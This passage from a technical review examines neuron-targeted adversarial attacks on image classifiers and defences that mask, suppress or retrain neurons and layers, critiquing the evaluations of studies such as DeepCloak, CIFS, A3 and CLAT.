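|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional | 71.5% | 84.0% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| 7 transformers | 18.9% | 25.0% | 44.9% | 53.5% |
| 18 hybrid or efficient designs | 35.4% | 53.6% | 74.1% | 79.1% |

Only the single-attempt column is a fair comparison with the earlier generators, which also had one attempt. With one attempt, aiming at one well-chosen channel worked better than aiming at the whole layer. More attempts helped because the generators produced different textures, but the gains levelled off after about 20 attempts.

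The gap between convolutional networks and transformers also appears with attacks that don't target neurons. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, used a standard gradient attack with momentum to make images for ResNet-50, with a larger limit of 16/255. The images fooled VGG-16 57.9% of the time but a vision transformer only 14.5%. Wang and colleagues also warn that studies of transferred attacks have sometimes used weak baselines. Nakka and Alahi compared NAT with only four other generator methods on these 41 networks, so its lead does not show that it beats every kind of transferred attack.

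Many channels made good targets. After the short training, all 512 generators had high success rates against VGG-16 itself. Among the 40 that received full training, average success across the 41 other networks ranged from 39.6% to 64.4% for a single attempt, and 35 of the 40 did better than LTP, which averaged 44.6%.

The exact choice of channels mattered little. When Nakka and Alahi used VGG-16 instead of DenseNet121 to choose the 40 channels, only half of the list stayed the same. With 40 attempts, success on convolutional networks was 95.6%, compared with 96.2% for the original list. Some channels are better targets than others, since the best single channel, number 391, gave the highest success on 23 of the 41 networks, but an attacker who couldn't use it would have plenty of alternatives.

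One channel seems to account for much of LTP's effect. The generator for channel 241 produces a texture that closely resembles LTP's, and its average success rate was 43.4%, almost the same as LTP's. This suggests that LTP works mainly by adding one texture to the image. It does not show that the texture fools a network through channel 241, because a circular pattern can disturb many later channels, and the attacked networks don't contain channel 241.

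### Attacks through borrowed networks

In transfer learning, engineers often take a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset, keep most of its layers, and retrain only the last ones for a new task. If the original network is public, an attacker can target its neurons without knowing anything about the new task.

Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, showed that one neuron can be enough for an attack to succeed under extreme conditions. They attacked face recognition systems built on VGG-Face, targeting a layer of 4,096 neurons. Their loss drives one neuron towards an activation of 1,000 and pushes all the others to zero or below. The others then contribute nothing, so the classifier picks the class with the largest weight from the active neuron, apart from the effect of any fixed bias. Systems that recognised five people matched 87.8% of the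 attack images to one of them with at least 99% confidence.

But Rezaei and Liu's target was more than 20 times the highest activation they saw for a real face, which was about 47. With a target of 50, the attack almost never worked. They also didn't require the change to the image to be small, and could start from a blank one. The experiment shows that an extreme value in one neuron can determine the label, which is very different from showing that a slight change to a photograph can.

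In *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025) attacked aerial-photograph classifiers made by retraining the last layers of ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG11 and VGG19. For each attack, they used ImageNet pictures to find a single perturbation, within the conventional limit of 16/255, that raised the chosen neuron's activation. They then added it to every aerial photograph.

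They compared three ways of choosing targets: one random neuron, a group of random neurons, and a group of 12 neurons with related activations. To build the last group, they started with one neuron and repeatedly added the neuron that shared the most information with those already chosen. The table gives the average accuracy of the four classifiers on two collections of aerial photographs, UCM and AID.

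| Photographs | No attack | One random neuron | Random group | Twelve related neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCM (21 classes) | 92.5% | 29.4% | 19.6% | 17.7% |
| AID (30 classes) | 89.3% | 19.6% | 11.8% | 9.3% |

Aiming the attack at a single random neuron caused most of the drop in accuracy. Targeting a group of neurons lowered accuracy by another 8 to 10 points, and choosing the group carefully instead of at random lowered it by only 2 or 3 more. If a few special neurons were responsible for the network's weakness, attacks on random neurons should have been much less effective.

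The strength of the push mattered more. In a test on neuron 2015 of ResNet50, accuracy was 86.5% when the attack aimed for the neuron's normal average, 58.2% when it aimed one standard deviation higher, and 5.3% at ten standard deviations. A far higher target of 5,000 was less effective, with accuracy at 18.4%.

Bai and colleagues also found that the target neuron changed dramatically while the other neurons changed only slightly. This is the best evidence in these studies that the target itself contributes to the error. But ResNet50 has 2,047 other neurons in that layer, and their small changes could together have a larger effect than the target's. For example, if the target rises by 2 and its weight difference is 0.5, it lowers the margin by 1. If each of the others changes by 0.02 in a harmful direction, with a weight difference of 0.05, together they lower the margin by about 2. Injecting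 only the target's attacked value into clean runs would show how much it contributes, but Bai and colleagues do not report such a test.

The perturbations also worked on classifiers built from different networks, though less reliably. A perturbation aimed at one neuron of ResNet18 reduced a ResNet50 classifier's accuracy on AID from 90.4% to 25.4%, and a MobileNet classifier's from 88.9% to 45.1%. A perturbation aimed at one neuron of VGG11 reduced a MobileNet classifier's accuracy on UCM only from 93.8% to 86.1%, but targeting 12 neurons reduced it to 72.8%. None of these classifiers contains the targeted neurons, so their errors must come from a more general sensitivity to the pattern added to the image.

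## Whether switching off the suspect neurons protects the network

If an engineer knew which neurons an attack works through, they could try switching them off. Earlier results are mixed. Xu and colleagues masked ten chosen channels and gained about 20 points of accuracy under attack, while Suri and Evans found no amount of pruning that made a network more robust and kept it accurate. Such results depend heavily on how the experimenters run the attack.

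### Attacking the altered network properly

A removal test sets the top-ranked neurons to zero. It needs several random masks for comparison, since a single one may do unusually well or badly by chance. It also needs an adaptive attack, with adversarial images made against the masked network rather than reused from the intact one.

Testing the masked network on adversarial images made for the intact one gives too favourable a result. Suppose that raising one pixel by the full limit changes the margin by −3 through channel A and by +2 through channel B. The net effect is −1, so an attack on the intact network raises the pixel. With A masked, the same change adds 2 to the margin, so a test with the old image would show an improvement. But an attacker who recomputes the gradient would lower the pixel instead and take 2 off the margin, twice the reduction the pixel caused before masking.

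A fresh attack can still fail for reasons of its own. If a network's logits are 10, 6 and 2, with the correct class first, the gradient of the standard loss with respect to the top logit has size 0.018. Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves every label unchanged but shrinks that gradient to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, where rounding errors can swamp it. Auto-PGD has a second loss that avoids this problem, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

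−(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), with the maximum over all i other than y

The numerator is the margin, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. In the example, the loss is −4/8 = −0.5, and it stays at −0.5 when the logits grow tenfold.

The attack's loss function can change the measured accuracy by several points even when gradients are not badly hidden. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, attacked a robust WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 70.28% under Auto-PGD with the standard loss, 68.23% with the DLR loss, and 67.29% under a slower version that tries several target classes in turn. On CIFAR-100, the three figures were 44.06%, 39.59% and 38.81%. A new version that switches from the standard loss to DLR came within 0.4 points of the slow attack on CIFAR-10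 in a seventh of the time, so a stronger test need not take much longer.

Running several similar attacks is a poor safeguard. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, all three iterative attacks tried on ResNet-20 suffered from hidden gradients when they used the standard loss. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) describes a defence that masks selected parts of the input during fine-tuning. This made convolutional networks substantially more robust to attacks that use the standard loss, but it is not a strong defence against every kind of loss.

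For this reason, many researchers now report accuracy under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD with different loss functions, one searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and one uses only the network's outputs. An image counts as correctly classified only if none of the four makes the network misclassify it.

### DeepCloak and the first 1%

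DeepCloak, from 2017, is the simplest study that removes neurons to test the idea that attacks use a few of them. Gao and colleagues started from the theory that classifiers learn unnecessary features that attackers exploit. An attacker can change such a feature a lot without changing what a person sees in the image.

To find these features, the method ranks the inputs to the final layer by their total change under FGSM. It then adds a mask that sets the most-changed inputs to zero. This needs no retraining, and a subset of the training images is enough to build the mask.

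Gao and colleagues tested the mask on three CIFAR-10 networks and a small network for handwritten digits, using FGSM with ε = 10 (presumably on a scale of 0 to 255). The largest mask covered 6% of the nodes in ResNet-164 and 10% in the other networks.

| Network | Nodes in layer | Attacked: no mask | Attacked: 1% masked | Attacked: largest mask | Clean: no mask | Clean: 1% masked | Clean: largest mask |
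|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-164 | 256 | 29.61% | 39.23% | 41.73% | 94.30% | 93.72% | 90.17% |
| VGG | 512 | 23.60% | 24.43% | 26.32% | 93.63% | 93.55% | 93.40% |
| Wide ResNet | 640 | 25.46% | 26.52% | 29.66% | 95.37% | 95.29% | 94.58% |
| Digit network | 200 | 55.86% | 56.04% | 58.39% | 98.27% | 98.21% | 98.07% |

In ResNet-164, masking two or three nodes raised accuracy under attack by almost 10 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by about half a point. Masking 2% of the nodes raised accuracy under attack by another 3 points, and larger masks gave no further gain. Gao and colleagues concluded that only a small percentage of features are important for adversarial images.

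That conclusion rests on one of the four networks. Masking the first 1% of nodes raised accuracy by about one point in the Wide ResNet and by less in VGG. In the digit network it added 0.18 points, or 18 of 10,000 test images, and masking 3% left the network slightly less accurate than no mask. In the Wide ResNet, masking the six or so most-changed nodes produced about a quarter of the gain from masking 64. The benefit seems to build gradually as many nodes are removed, rather than come from removing a few critical ones.

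The attack was also weak. One-step FGSM left the unprotected CIFAR-10 networks with accuracies of 24% to 30%, whereas a many-step attack would normally bring an ordinary network close to zero. Gao and colleagues also probably did not recompute the perturbations for each mask. They describe generating an adversarial version of every test image and testing "all adversarial samples on each DNN model", which implies that they used the same set for every mask. The 10-point gain may therefore mean only that perturbations computed for the original network work less well on the masked one.

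The DeepCloak paper compares its method with a random mask of the same size, but it gives the result only as a graph and does not discuss the size of the difference. It describes a single fixed random mask. When a mask covers two or three nodes out of 256, one random choice is weak evidence about random masks in general.

A further experiment used a separate mask for each class, since some features may matter only for certain labels. With few nodes masked, the separate masks did slightly worse than one mask for all classes. Gao and colleagues suggest that the separate masks biased the network towards particular labels. If so, the result does not show whether the vulnerable nodes differ between classes.

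DeepCloak is thus weaker evidence for critical neurons than the ten-channel mask of Xu and colleagues, who used PGD and reported a clear difference from random channels. A convincing test, which neither group ran in full, would mask the top-ranked neurons of several architectures, compare the results with those of many random masks, and rerun AutoAttack against every masked network.

### Removing neurons without choosing them

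Random controls are especially important here because several defences rely on removing neurons at random, although they do so at different times.

Stochastic activation pruning, which Dhillon and colleagues proposed in 2018, randomly drops activations each time the network runs, with small ones more likely to be dropped, so the attacker's gradient changes from run to run. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated this defence the same year by averaging the gradient over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation. If each run adds independent random error to the gradient, averaging 100 runs cuts that error about tenfold. Their attack reduced the defended network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero, which showed that the pruning had made the gradient harder to use without making adversarial images hard to find.

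In *Random Mask*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2020) permanently removed neurons before training, so the attacker faces a fixed network with no randomness to average out. They define a neuron as a single position within a channel, which means a mask can switch off a filter in some parts of the image and leave it active in others. They argue that a filter masked in this way responds less to a feature in the wrong place, such as a patch of panda fur that an attack has altered to look like a monkey's face.

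The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images and on adversarial images made for another network, DenseNet-121. The PGD attack took 20 steps and could change each pixel value by at most 16 on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Neurons removed at random | FGSM | PGD | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.91% | 2.96% | 95.33% |
| 50% in early layers | 30.86% | 26.50% | 93.39% |
| 70% in early layers | 48.57% | 47.76% | 91.83% |
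| 90% in early layers | 79.93% | 83.08% | 87.68% |
| 50% in late layers | 10.76% | 2.57% | 94.94% |
| 70% in late layers | 11.23% | 3.24% | 94.61% |

Removing 90% of the early neurons without ranking them raised accuracy under PGD by 80 points, far more than DeepCloak achieved. Most of that rise may come from testing with perturbations made for another network, DenseNet-121. A network trained with large gaps learns different filters, so those perturbations may work less well against it. In a separate comparison on transferred images, a randomly masked network scored 90.30% under PGD and an adversarially trained one 86.00%. Yet Yan and colleagues report that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached only 46.6% when PGD attacked it directly, so a network can score well on transferred images and still make many errors under a direct attack.

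Luo and colleagues say that their masks also help against direct attacks, and not because they hide gradients. They found that the adversarial images made for masked networks often fooled people too. If an attack made an image of a cat look like a frog to people, the image would no longer be an adversarial example in the usual sense.

Randomly removing neurons from late layers gave almost no protection, even on transferred images. DeepCloak masked the last layer, so if its gain in ResNet-164 is real, random removal may not reproduce it. But Luo and colleagues removed neurons before training, which let the remaining ones compensate, while DeepCloak masked a network that was already trained. The right control for DeepCloak is therefore a random mask on the same trained network.

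Networks can also become more robust without losing any neurons. In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) trained three small convolutional networks on a graphics processor running at about 0.8 volts instead of its normal 1.03. Low voltage makes some calculations slightly wrong. When the researchers repeated a multiplication a billion times, nearly all the errors fell in the digits that hold a number's fine precision. These errors were too small to change the labels a finished network assigned, but they affected every calculation throughout training.

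Omidi and colleagues ran the trained networks at normal voltage and attacked them directly with 100-step PGD. The networks trained at low voltage were more accurate at every attack strength except those that reduced both versions to zero accuracy. Low-voltage training also helped when combined with adversarial training, although the benefit was smaller for MobileNetV3, the deepest of the three networks. The researchers suggest that low-voltage errors during training make a network rely less on sharp boundaries between classes. They used only PGD, so a test with a different loss would be a useful check.

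Large-scale pruning for an unrelated purpose can have a similar effect. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) describes a way to remove 80% of a network's connections to improve its performance on unfamiliar kinds of images. Under PGD at the middle of five attack strengths, the pruned network scored 69.32% on the PACS dataset, compared with 35.52% for the full network. On the OfficeHome dataset, the scores were 34.49% and 19.11%. The pruning method does not use information about how connections respond to attacks, so its benefit cannot come from singling out the connections that attacks use.

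These results do not rule out critical neurons. Random faults and pruning before or during training change what a network learns, while masking neurons in a trained network tests the ones it already has. But many changes to a network raise its accuracy under attack, so a removal test needs a closely matched random control to separate the effect of the chosen neurons from this general effect.

### Turning channels down for each image

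A fixed mask removes a channel for every image, including those whose correct classification depends on it. Later defences adjust channels separately for each image, and usually use adversarial training as well.

Attacks activate a network's channels unusually evenly, and channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS), a method from 2021, tries to counter this. It uses a small extra classifier to judge how important each channel is, and suppresses the unimportant ones. Yan and colleagues objected that CAS's designers had not shown that it suppresses the channels an attack over-activates. Later that year they introduced channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS), which adjusts each channel according to its effect on the prediction.

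Part of their motivation was a difference between classes. Their adversarially trained ResNet-18 labelled 69.0% of attacked cars correctly but only 16.7% of attacked cats. For cars, the most active channels generally had the largest weights for the correct class, but for cats, many of the most active channels had smaller weights.

CIFS works in three steps. An extra network, the probe, makes a provisional prediction from a layer's channels. The method then calculates the gradient g of the probe's top few logits with respect to each channel. Finally, it multiplies the channel by a number that depends on g, for example

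m = 1 / (1 + exp(−αg))

With α = 10, a channel with g = 0.5 keeps 99% of its activation, and one with g = −0.5 keeps less than 1%.

An attack can also fool the probe. If CIFS used only the probe's top prediction, a wrong prediction would strengthen the channels that support the wrong class. CIFS therefore sums at least the top two logits, since the correct class is often among the next-highest. On CIFAR-10, Yan and colleagues report a gain of 4 points for ResNet-18 under a 100-step PGD attack.

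Selecting channels separately for each image can also hide gradients. If a tiny change to the image alters which channels are selected, the gradient at one point poorly predicts what happens a short distance away. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only a layer's k largest activations, as an example. Other researchers later found that its apparent robustness came from hidden gradients.

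Gonçalves and colleagues compared several of these defences under the same conditions. They included FSR (feature separation and recalibration), a 2023 method that tries to correct unreliable features because they may still hold useful information, and their own module, A3, which turns channels down by a variable amount. The figures are for a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with ε = 8/255.

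| Added to adversarial training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.04% | 47.51% | 44.28% |
| CAS | 82.45% | 48.93% | 43.40% |
| CIFS | 80.62% | 49.45% | 43.65% |
| FSR | 82.78% | 50.05% | 45.92% |
| A3 | 84.37% | 57.01% | 47.28% |

CAS and CIFS raised accuracy under PGD but lowered it under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues also tested both methods under AutoAttack with two architectures, three datasets and three kinds of adversarial training, and both scored below adversarial training alone in all 18 combinations. FSR scored above it in 14 of the 18. Suppressing the channels that seem to favour the wrong class evidently does not stop an attacker who can try other losses.

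A3 did better, with gains of between 0.9 and 4.3 points under AutoAttack in all 18 settings. It learns to select some of a layer's channels for each image. If s₁ is the total activation in the layer and s₂ is the total in the selected channels, it calculates

f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁)

and multiplies the selected channels by 1 − f and the others by f. If the layer's total is 1,000 and the selected channels hold 900 of it, f is 0.985, so the selected channels keep 1.5% of their activation and the others 98.5%. During training, A3 also runs in reverse, amplifying the activations to produce worse predictions that serve as a bad example.

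Gonçalves and colleagues then changed what the module did in the finished network. This was in effect a test of removing the channels the module had learned to select.

| Treatment of the channels after training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3 turns channels down as designed | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |
| A3 switched off | 85.11% | 51.56% | 46.72% |
| Selected channels set to zero | 85.04% | 51.02% | 46.55% |
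| All other channels set to zero | 32.40% | 19.65% | 15.13% |

Setting the selected channels to zero left clean accuracy almost unchanged but gave no protection against the attacks. This is unusually direct evidence against the hope that a defender can stop an attack by finding and removing dispensable channels. However, the network was adversarially trained, and its weaknesses may differ from those of an ordinary network.

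With A3 switched off, the network still scored 46.72% under AutoAttack, 2.4 points more than a network with adversarial training alone. Adjusting the channels of each image therefore accounted for only about 0.6 of the 3-point gain. The rest came from training with the module, which changed what the network learned. Consistent with this, activations in the A3 network already showed a separate group of low values on attacked images before the module adjusted anything.

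The results from moving the module do not point to a special set of neurons either. ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.02% with the module after the first block, almost the same as with it after the fourth. Accuracy was 44.75% with the module after the third block, and fell to 36.87% with modules after both the third and fourth.

The large gain under PGD may overstate how much A3 protects the network. Switching A3 on raised accuracy by 7.1 points under the 20-step PGD attack but by 0.6 under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues checked for hidden gradients and found that accuracy fell as PGD took more steps and as the perturbation limit grew, and that an attack using only the network's outputs was weaker than attacks using gradients. These results make severely hidden gradients unlikely, but they don't remove the difference between the two attacks, so most of the PGD gain reflects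 the limits of that attack more than the robustness of the network. An attack designed specifically for A3 might also do better than AutoAttack, which is a standard package.

All these modules improve accuracy under attack much less than adversarial training does. An ordinary ResNet-18 in Yan and colleagues' experiments had 0% accuracy under PGD. Adversarial training alone gave Gonçalves and colleagues' network 44.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the best module added 3 points.

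### Retraining a few layers

Removing neurons may be too crude, since a damaged layer could perhaps learn to do its work more safely. Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality Leveraged Adversarial Training (CLAT) for Boosted Performance via Parameter Efficiency*, looked for the layers that contribute most to a network's vulnerability and retrained only those. They first define a layer's weakness as

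Wᵢ = (1/Nᵢ) · average of ‖Fᵢ(x′) − Fᵢ(x)‖₂

where Fᵢ(x) is the output of layer i, which has Nᵢ values, and x′ is an attacked image. A layer's criticality is its weakness divided by that of the layer before it, Cᵢ = Wᵢ / Wᵢ₋₁. If the weakness is 0.02 before a layer and 0.06 after it, the criticality is 3.

CLAT starts with a partly trained network, usually after 50 rounds of adversarial training. It selects about 5% of the layers, freezes the others, and trains the selected layers to change less under attack while still classifying clean images correctly. Every ten rounds it measures criticality again and selects new layers. A batch of ten images generally identified the same top layers as a larger batch.

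The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD. The random version changed which layers it retrained during training, as CLAT does, but picked them at random. The fixed version kept CLAT's first choice of layers throughout.

| Network | Adversarial training | CLAT | Random layers | Fixed critical layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 58.15% | 60.60% | 51.35% | 57.01% |
| ResNet-50 | 56.35% | 59.54% | 51.44% | 54.22% |
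| ResNet-18 | 53.63% | 55.37% | 51.03% | Not reported |

CLAT beat random layer selection by 4 to 9 points, which is good evidence that the choice of layers matters for this kind of training. Clean accuracy also rose slightly. The version that trained the same layers throughout did worse than ordinary adversarial training, so there was no short list of faulty layers that an engineer could repair once. Gopal and colleagues explain that this approach tends to overfit the chosen layers, and that retraining a layer can make it less critical than some of the frozen ones.

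CLAT also improved networks that had no prior adversarial training, bringing accuracy under PGD to 34.45% for ResNet-18 and 35.67% for ResNet-50. These results are well short of full adversarial training, but they show that retraining a small part of a network at a time can remove much of its weakness to this attack.

Like raw changes in activation, the criticality score has a problem of scale. If every value in two layers changes by the same amount, but the second layer has a quarter as many values, dividing by N makes the second layer's weakness twice as large. The score is therefore biased towards layers that shrink the representation. For ResNet-50, only one of the top five critical layers on CIFAR-10 was also in the top five on CIFAR-100, although Gopal and colleagues describe the critical layers as nearly identical across datasets.

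CLAT's robustness under stronger attacks is less certain. Gopal and colleagues tested it with one component of AutoAttack, Auto-PGD with the standard loss, and reported gains of 1.2 to 2.5 points over adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Al-Najjar and Jelasity found that the same component overestimated a robust network's accuracy by 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 5 on CIFAR-100. The error may affect CLAT and the adversarially trained network equally and leave CLAT's lead intact, but the results for CAS and CIFS show that a lead under one attack can disappear under AutoAttack.

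Even if CLAT's lead were secure, it would only show which layers are weak, because CLAT retrains every channel in the layers it selects. Its results are consistent with either a few critical channels per layer or small weaknesses in every channel.

### Strengthening "witness" neurons

Tao, Ma and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018). They looked for neurons in a face recognition network that respond to recognisable features such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and called these neurons witnesses. They then made a second version of the network, strengthening the witnesses and weakening the other neurons. The system flagged an image as adversarial if the two versions identified the face as different people. The researchers reported that the system detected 94% of adversarial images from seven kinds of attack and wrongly flagged about 10% of clean ones.

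Nicholas Carlini's 2019 reply, *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, concludes that it is not. Carlini attacked the system with knowledge of how it worked and evaded detection. The 94% figure came from attacks designed to fool only the original network, so the second version had an advantage much like that of a masked network tested on adversarial images made for the unmasked one. An attacker who knows about the second version can search for a perturbation that makes both versions give the same wrong name.

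Carlini's result does not settle whether the witness neurons respond to eyes and noses. An attack can change a neuron that has a clear meaning, and strengthening that neuron then also strengthens the change.

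## Whether the neurons that accuracy depends on are the ones attacks use

Switching off the neurons that attacks rely on works best as a defence if the network doesn't need them to recognise ordinary images. Otherwise, it damages the classifier as well. Earlier results are mixed. When Xu and colleagues masked ten channels, accuracy on clean images fell only a little, but pruning the neurons that Suri and Evans ranked as most sensitive reduced it much more.

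A network's accuracy can depend on a neuron that an attack hardly uses. For example, a channel with a clean activation of 4 and a margin weight of 0.5 would contribute 2.0 to the margin, so the network would depend on it. If an attack lowered its activation by only 0.1, the margin would fall by 0.05. An attack can also use neurons that accuracy on clean images doesn't depend on, such as the channels described earlier that are inactive until an attack activates them.

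Testing whether attacks use the neurons that accuracy depends on takes two measurements. Removing neurons and testing the network on clean images shows which ones accuracy depends on, and swapping activations between clean and attacked images shows which ones the attack works through. The two lists will overlap somewhat even if they are unrelated. If each contains a random tenth of a layer, they will share about a tenth of their members, so only a larger overlap is evidence that attacks tend to use the neurons accuracy depends on.

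### Removing one neuron at a time

Two studies from 2018 looked at how much accuracy depends on single neurons. In one, as Chen and colleagues recount, Morcos and colleagues asked whether selective neurons, which respond mainly to one class, are the most important. They removed neurons and found that a neuron's selectivity did not predict how much it contributed to performance on new images. Easily interpreted neurons were no more important than the rest.

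Zhou and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy separately for each class and found that accuracy on particular classes depended mostly on a small number of neurons. An average over all classes can hide this. If removing a neuron cuts accuracy on one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from 80% to 30%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points.

An attack acts on one image at a time, so a neuron that seems dispensable on average may be essential for the image under attack. In restoration tests, Rathi and Yu found that the channel that mattered most to an attack depended on the image and the target class. Comparing a fixed list of important neurons with a fixed list of attacked neurons could therefore miss an overlap that exists for each image.

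### Critical neurons in four classifiers

Diviš and Hrúz (2021), in *Neural Criticality*, borrowed an idea from car safety, where engineers look for single parts whose failure would make a whole system fail. They set one filter's weights to zero, ran the network on an image and gave the filter a criticality score. If the network still chose the correct class, the score was the drop in its confidence. If it chose a wrong class with confidence p, the score was 1/(1 − p), capped at 2. For example, a drop in confidence from 0.9 to 0.7 scores 0.2, and a wrong answer with confidence 0.4 scores 1.67.

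They tested four ImageNet classifiers on 150 images from each of two classes, street signs and mountain bikes, using only images the networks classified with confidence above 0.8. In VGG16 and ResNet50V2, criticality was low and spread across the layers. MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 had several neurons with criticality scores above 1, meaning that removing just one could change the label. Many of these neurons were in early projection layers, which compress the network's information into a few channels.

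How much accuracy depends on single neurons thus varies with the architecture. In MobileNetV2, Diviš and Hrúz found that removing a single neuron left average accuracy on mountain bikes below 80% until they reached about the 50th most critical one. In VGG16 and ResNet50V2, removing any one of the 20 most critical neurons had little effect.

They then masked the critical neurons while the networks classified images attacked with a repeated version of FGSM. This generally did not improve accuracy. Diviš and Hrúz concluded that the results did not support their hypothesis that only critical neurons let attacks succeed.

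However, the test can't show that attacks avoid critical neurons, because masking a neuron removes its remaining support for the correct class along with the attack's effect on it. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the correct class's margin on a clean image, and an attack reduces this to 1. Masking the neuron lowers the margin by another 1, which makes the prediction worse even though the attack worked partly through that neuron. Restoring the neuron's clean activation would instead raise the margin by 2 and reveal its role in the attack.

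A few critical neurons in the projection layers of MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 raised accuracy on attacked images when masked. Attacks may therefore use some of the neurons that accuracy depends on. But the attacked images seem to have been made for the intact networks, so masking may only have disrupted perturbations tuned to those networks. The test also covered only critical neurons, so it is unclear whether masking less critical ones would have helped as often.

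Diviš and Hrúz suggest using these neurons to help detect attacks. A car's vision system could occasionally mask some of them for a single video frame and check whether its output changes in an unusual way, which might be a sign of an attack.

### "Fragile" kernels in the first layer

*Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (Pravin, Martino and colleagues, 2022) makes the most direct claim that attacks target the neurons that accuracy depends on. They studied the first convolutional layer of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, trained on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. They chose this layer because every later layer builds on its output.

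First they removed the layer's kernels (filters) one at a time, measured the network's accuracy after each removal, and averaged these accuracies. A kernel was "fragile" if removing it left accuracy below this average, and "null" if accuracy stayed above it.

This definition can label a kernel fragile even if accuracy barely depends on it. Suppose removing each of four kernels in turn leaves accuracies of 74%, 75%, 75% and 75%. The average is 74.75%, so the first kernel counts as fragile, although removing it lowers accuracy by only one point more than removing any of the others. Unless all the results are equal, at least one kernel will be labelled fragile.

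Next they measured how much an FGSM attack changed each kernel's output, using a score much like Zhang and colleagues' neuron sensitivity. For each image, they averaged this change separately over the fragile kernels and the null kernels. If the fragile average was larger, they counted the attack on that image as targeting the fragile kernels.

In a ResNet-50, 37% of the kernels were fragile, and these changed more on average than the null kernels in about 89% of the images. In the paper's results section, these figures are for a network trained on handwritten digits for 10 epochs (passes through the training data), but in the conclusion they are for one trained on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs. The discrepancy matters because the two tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

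The 89% is a share of images and does not measure how much of the attack went through the fragile kernels. The first layer of a standard ResNet-50 has 64 kernels, and 37% of them is about 24, which is too many to call "a few". Suppose that on every image the 24 fragile kernels each change by 1.1 and the other 40 each change by 1.0. The fragile kernels would then have the larger average change in 100% of the images, but they would account for only 26.4 of a total change of 66.4. That is about 40%, barely more than their share of the layer.

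The count also includes every test image, even those that didn't fool the network when attacked, and the attacks were fairly weak. In a ResNet-50 trained for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, FGSM with ε = 0.01 reduced accuracy from 75.87% to 58.88%. On handwritten digits, even a perturbation limit of 0.34 reduced it only from 99.42% to 79.4%. In both cases, the network would still have correctly classified most of the images it got right without an attack, so their activations are weak evidence of how attacks cause errors.

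The link between fragile kernels and attacks also weakened with training. As Pravin and colleagues increased ResNet-50's training on CIFAR-10 from 10 to 100 epochs, the network became more accurate on both clean and attacked images. Under small perturbations, the images then split more evenly between those in which the fragile kernels changed more and those in which the null kernels did. Pravin and colleagues take this as a sign that a more robust network spreads an attack across its layer. The link was therefore weakest in the best-trained network under small perturbations, the conditions most like an ordinary adversarial attack.

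They found more fragile kernels in ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 than in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Some kernels were fragile at every training stage tested, and others only at certain stages. A kernel's importance can therefore depend on when in training researchers measure it.

Pravin and colleagues also proposed a repair. They simplified the null kernels to remove what they assumed was noise, and multiplied the weights of the fragile kernels by a number slightly above 1, so that an attack would need a larger perturbation to alter them. This reduced the share of images in which the fragile kernels changed more, and they conclude that it made a briefly trained network more robust. But amplifying a kernel also amplifies any disturbance that reaches it. If an image produces a response of 10 and the attack changes it by 1, multiplying the weights by 1.2 gives a response of 12 and a change of 1.2, which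 is still a tenth of the response.

The experiment suggests that important first-layer kernels tend to change somewhat more under attack. Kernel size could explain part of this, since larger filters pass on larger changes and may also contribute more to classifying clean images. A stronger test would restore the clean activations of the 24 fragile kernels, then those of 24 null ones, and compare how many predictions each restoration corrects. Coppola and Lee showed that injections into three first-layer channels of ResNet-20 can be enough to cause errors, but they did not test whether clean accuracy depended most on those three channels.

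### Are the largest weights the important ones?

Engineers who shrink networks often delete the smallest weights, assuming that large weights matter most. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues tested this assumption on LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They studied individual weights, so their results concern the connections between neurons more than the neurons themselves.

In their first experiment, they ranked the weights by size, then ranked them again by how much accuracy fell when each weight alone was set to zero. On CIFAR-10, the top tenths of the two lists shared slightly more than 25% of their weights, the largest overlap they found for any tenth. Two unrelated lists would share about 10%, so large weights were more likely than others to be important, but most of the largest tenth were not in the most important tenth.

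The true overlap may be higher, because the effect of one weight is very hard to measure in a large network. Chen and colleagues tested on 6,000 images, so the smallest possible change in accuracy is 1/6,000, or about 0.017 percentage points. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and for most of them, removing one alone probably changes few predicted labels or none. Chen and colleagues warn that the ranking by importance is noisier for the ResNets than for the much smaller LeNet-5.

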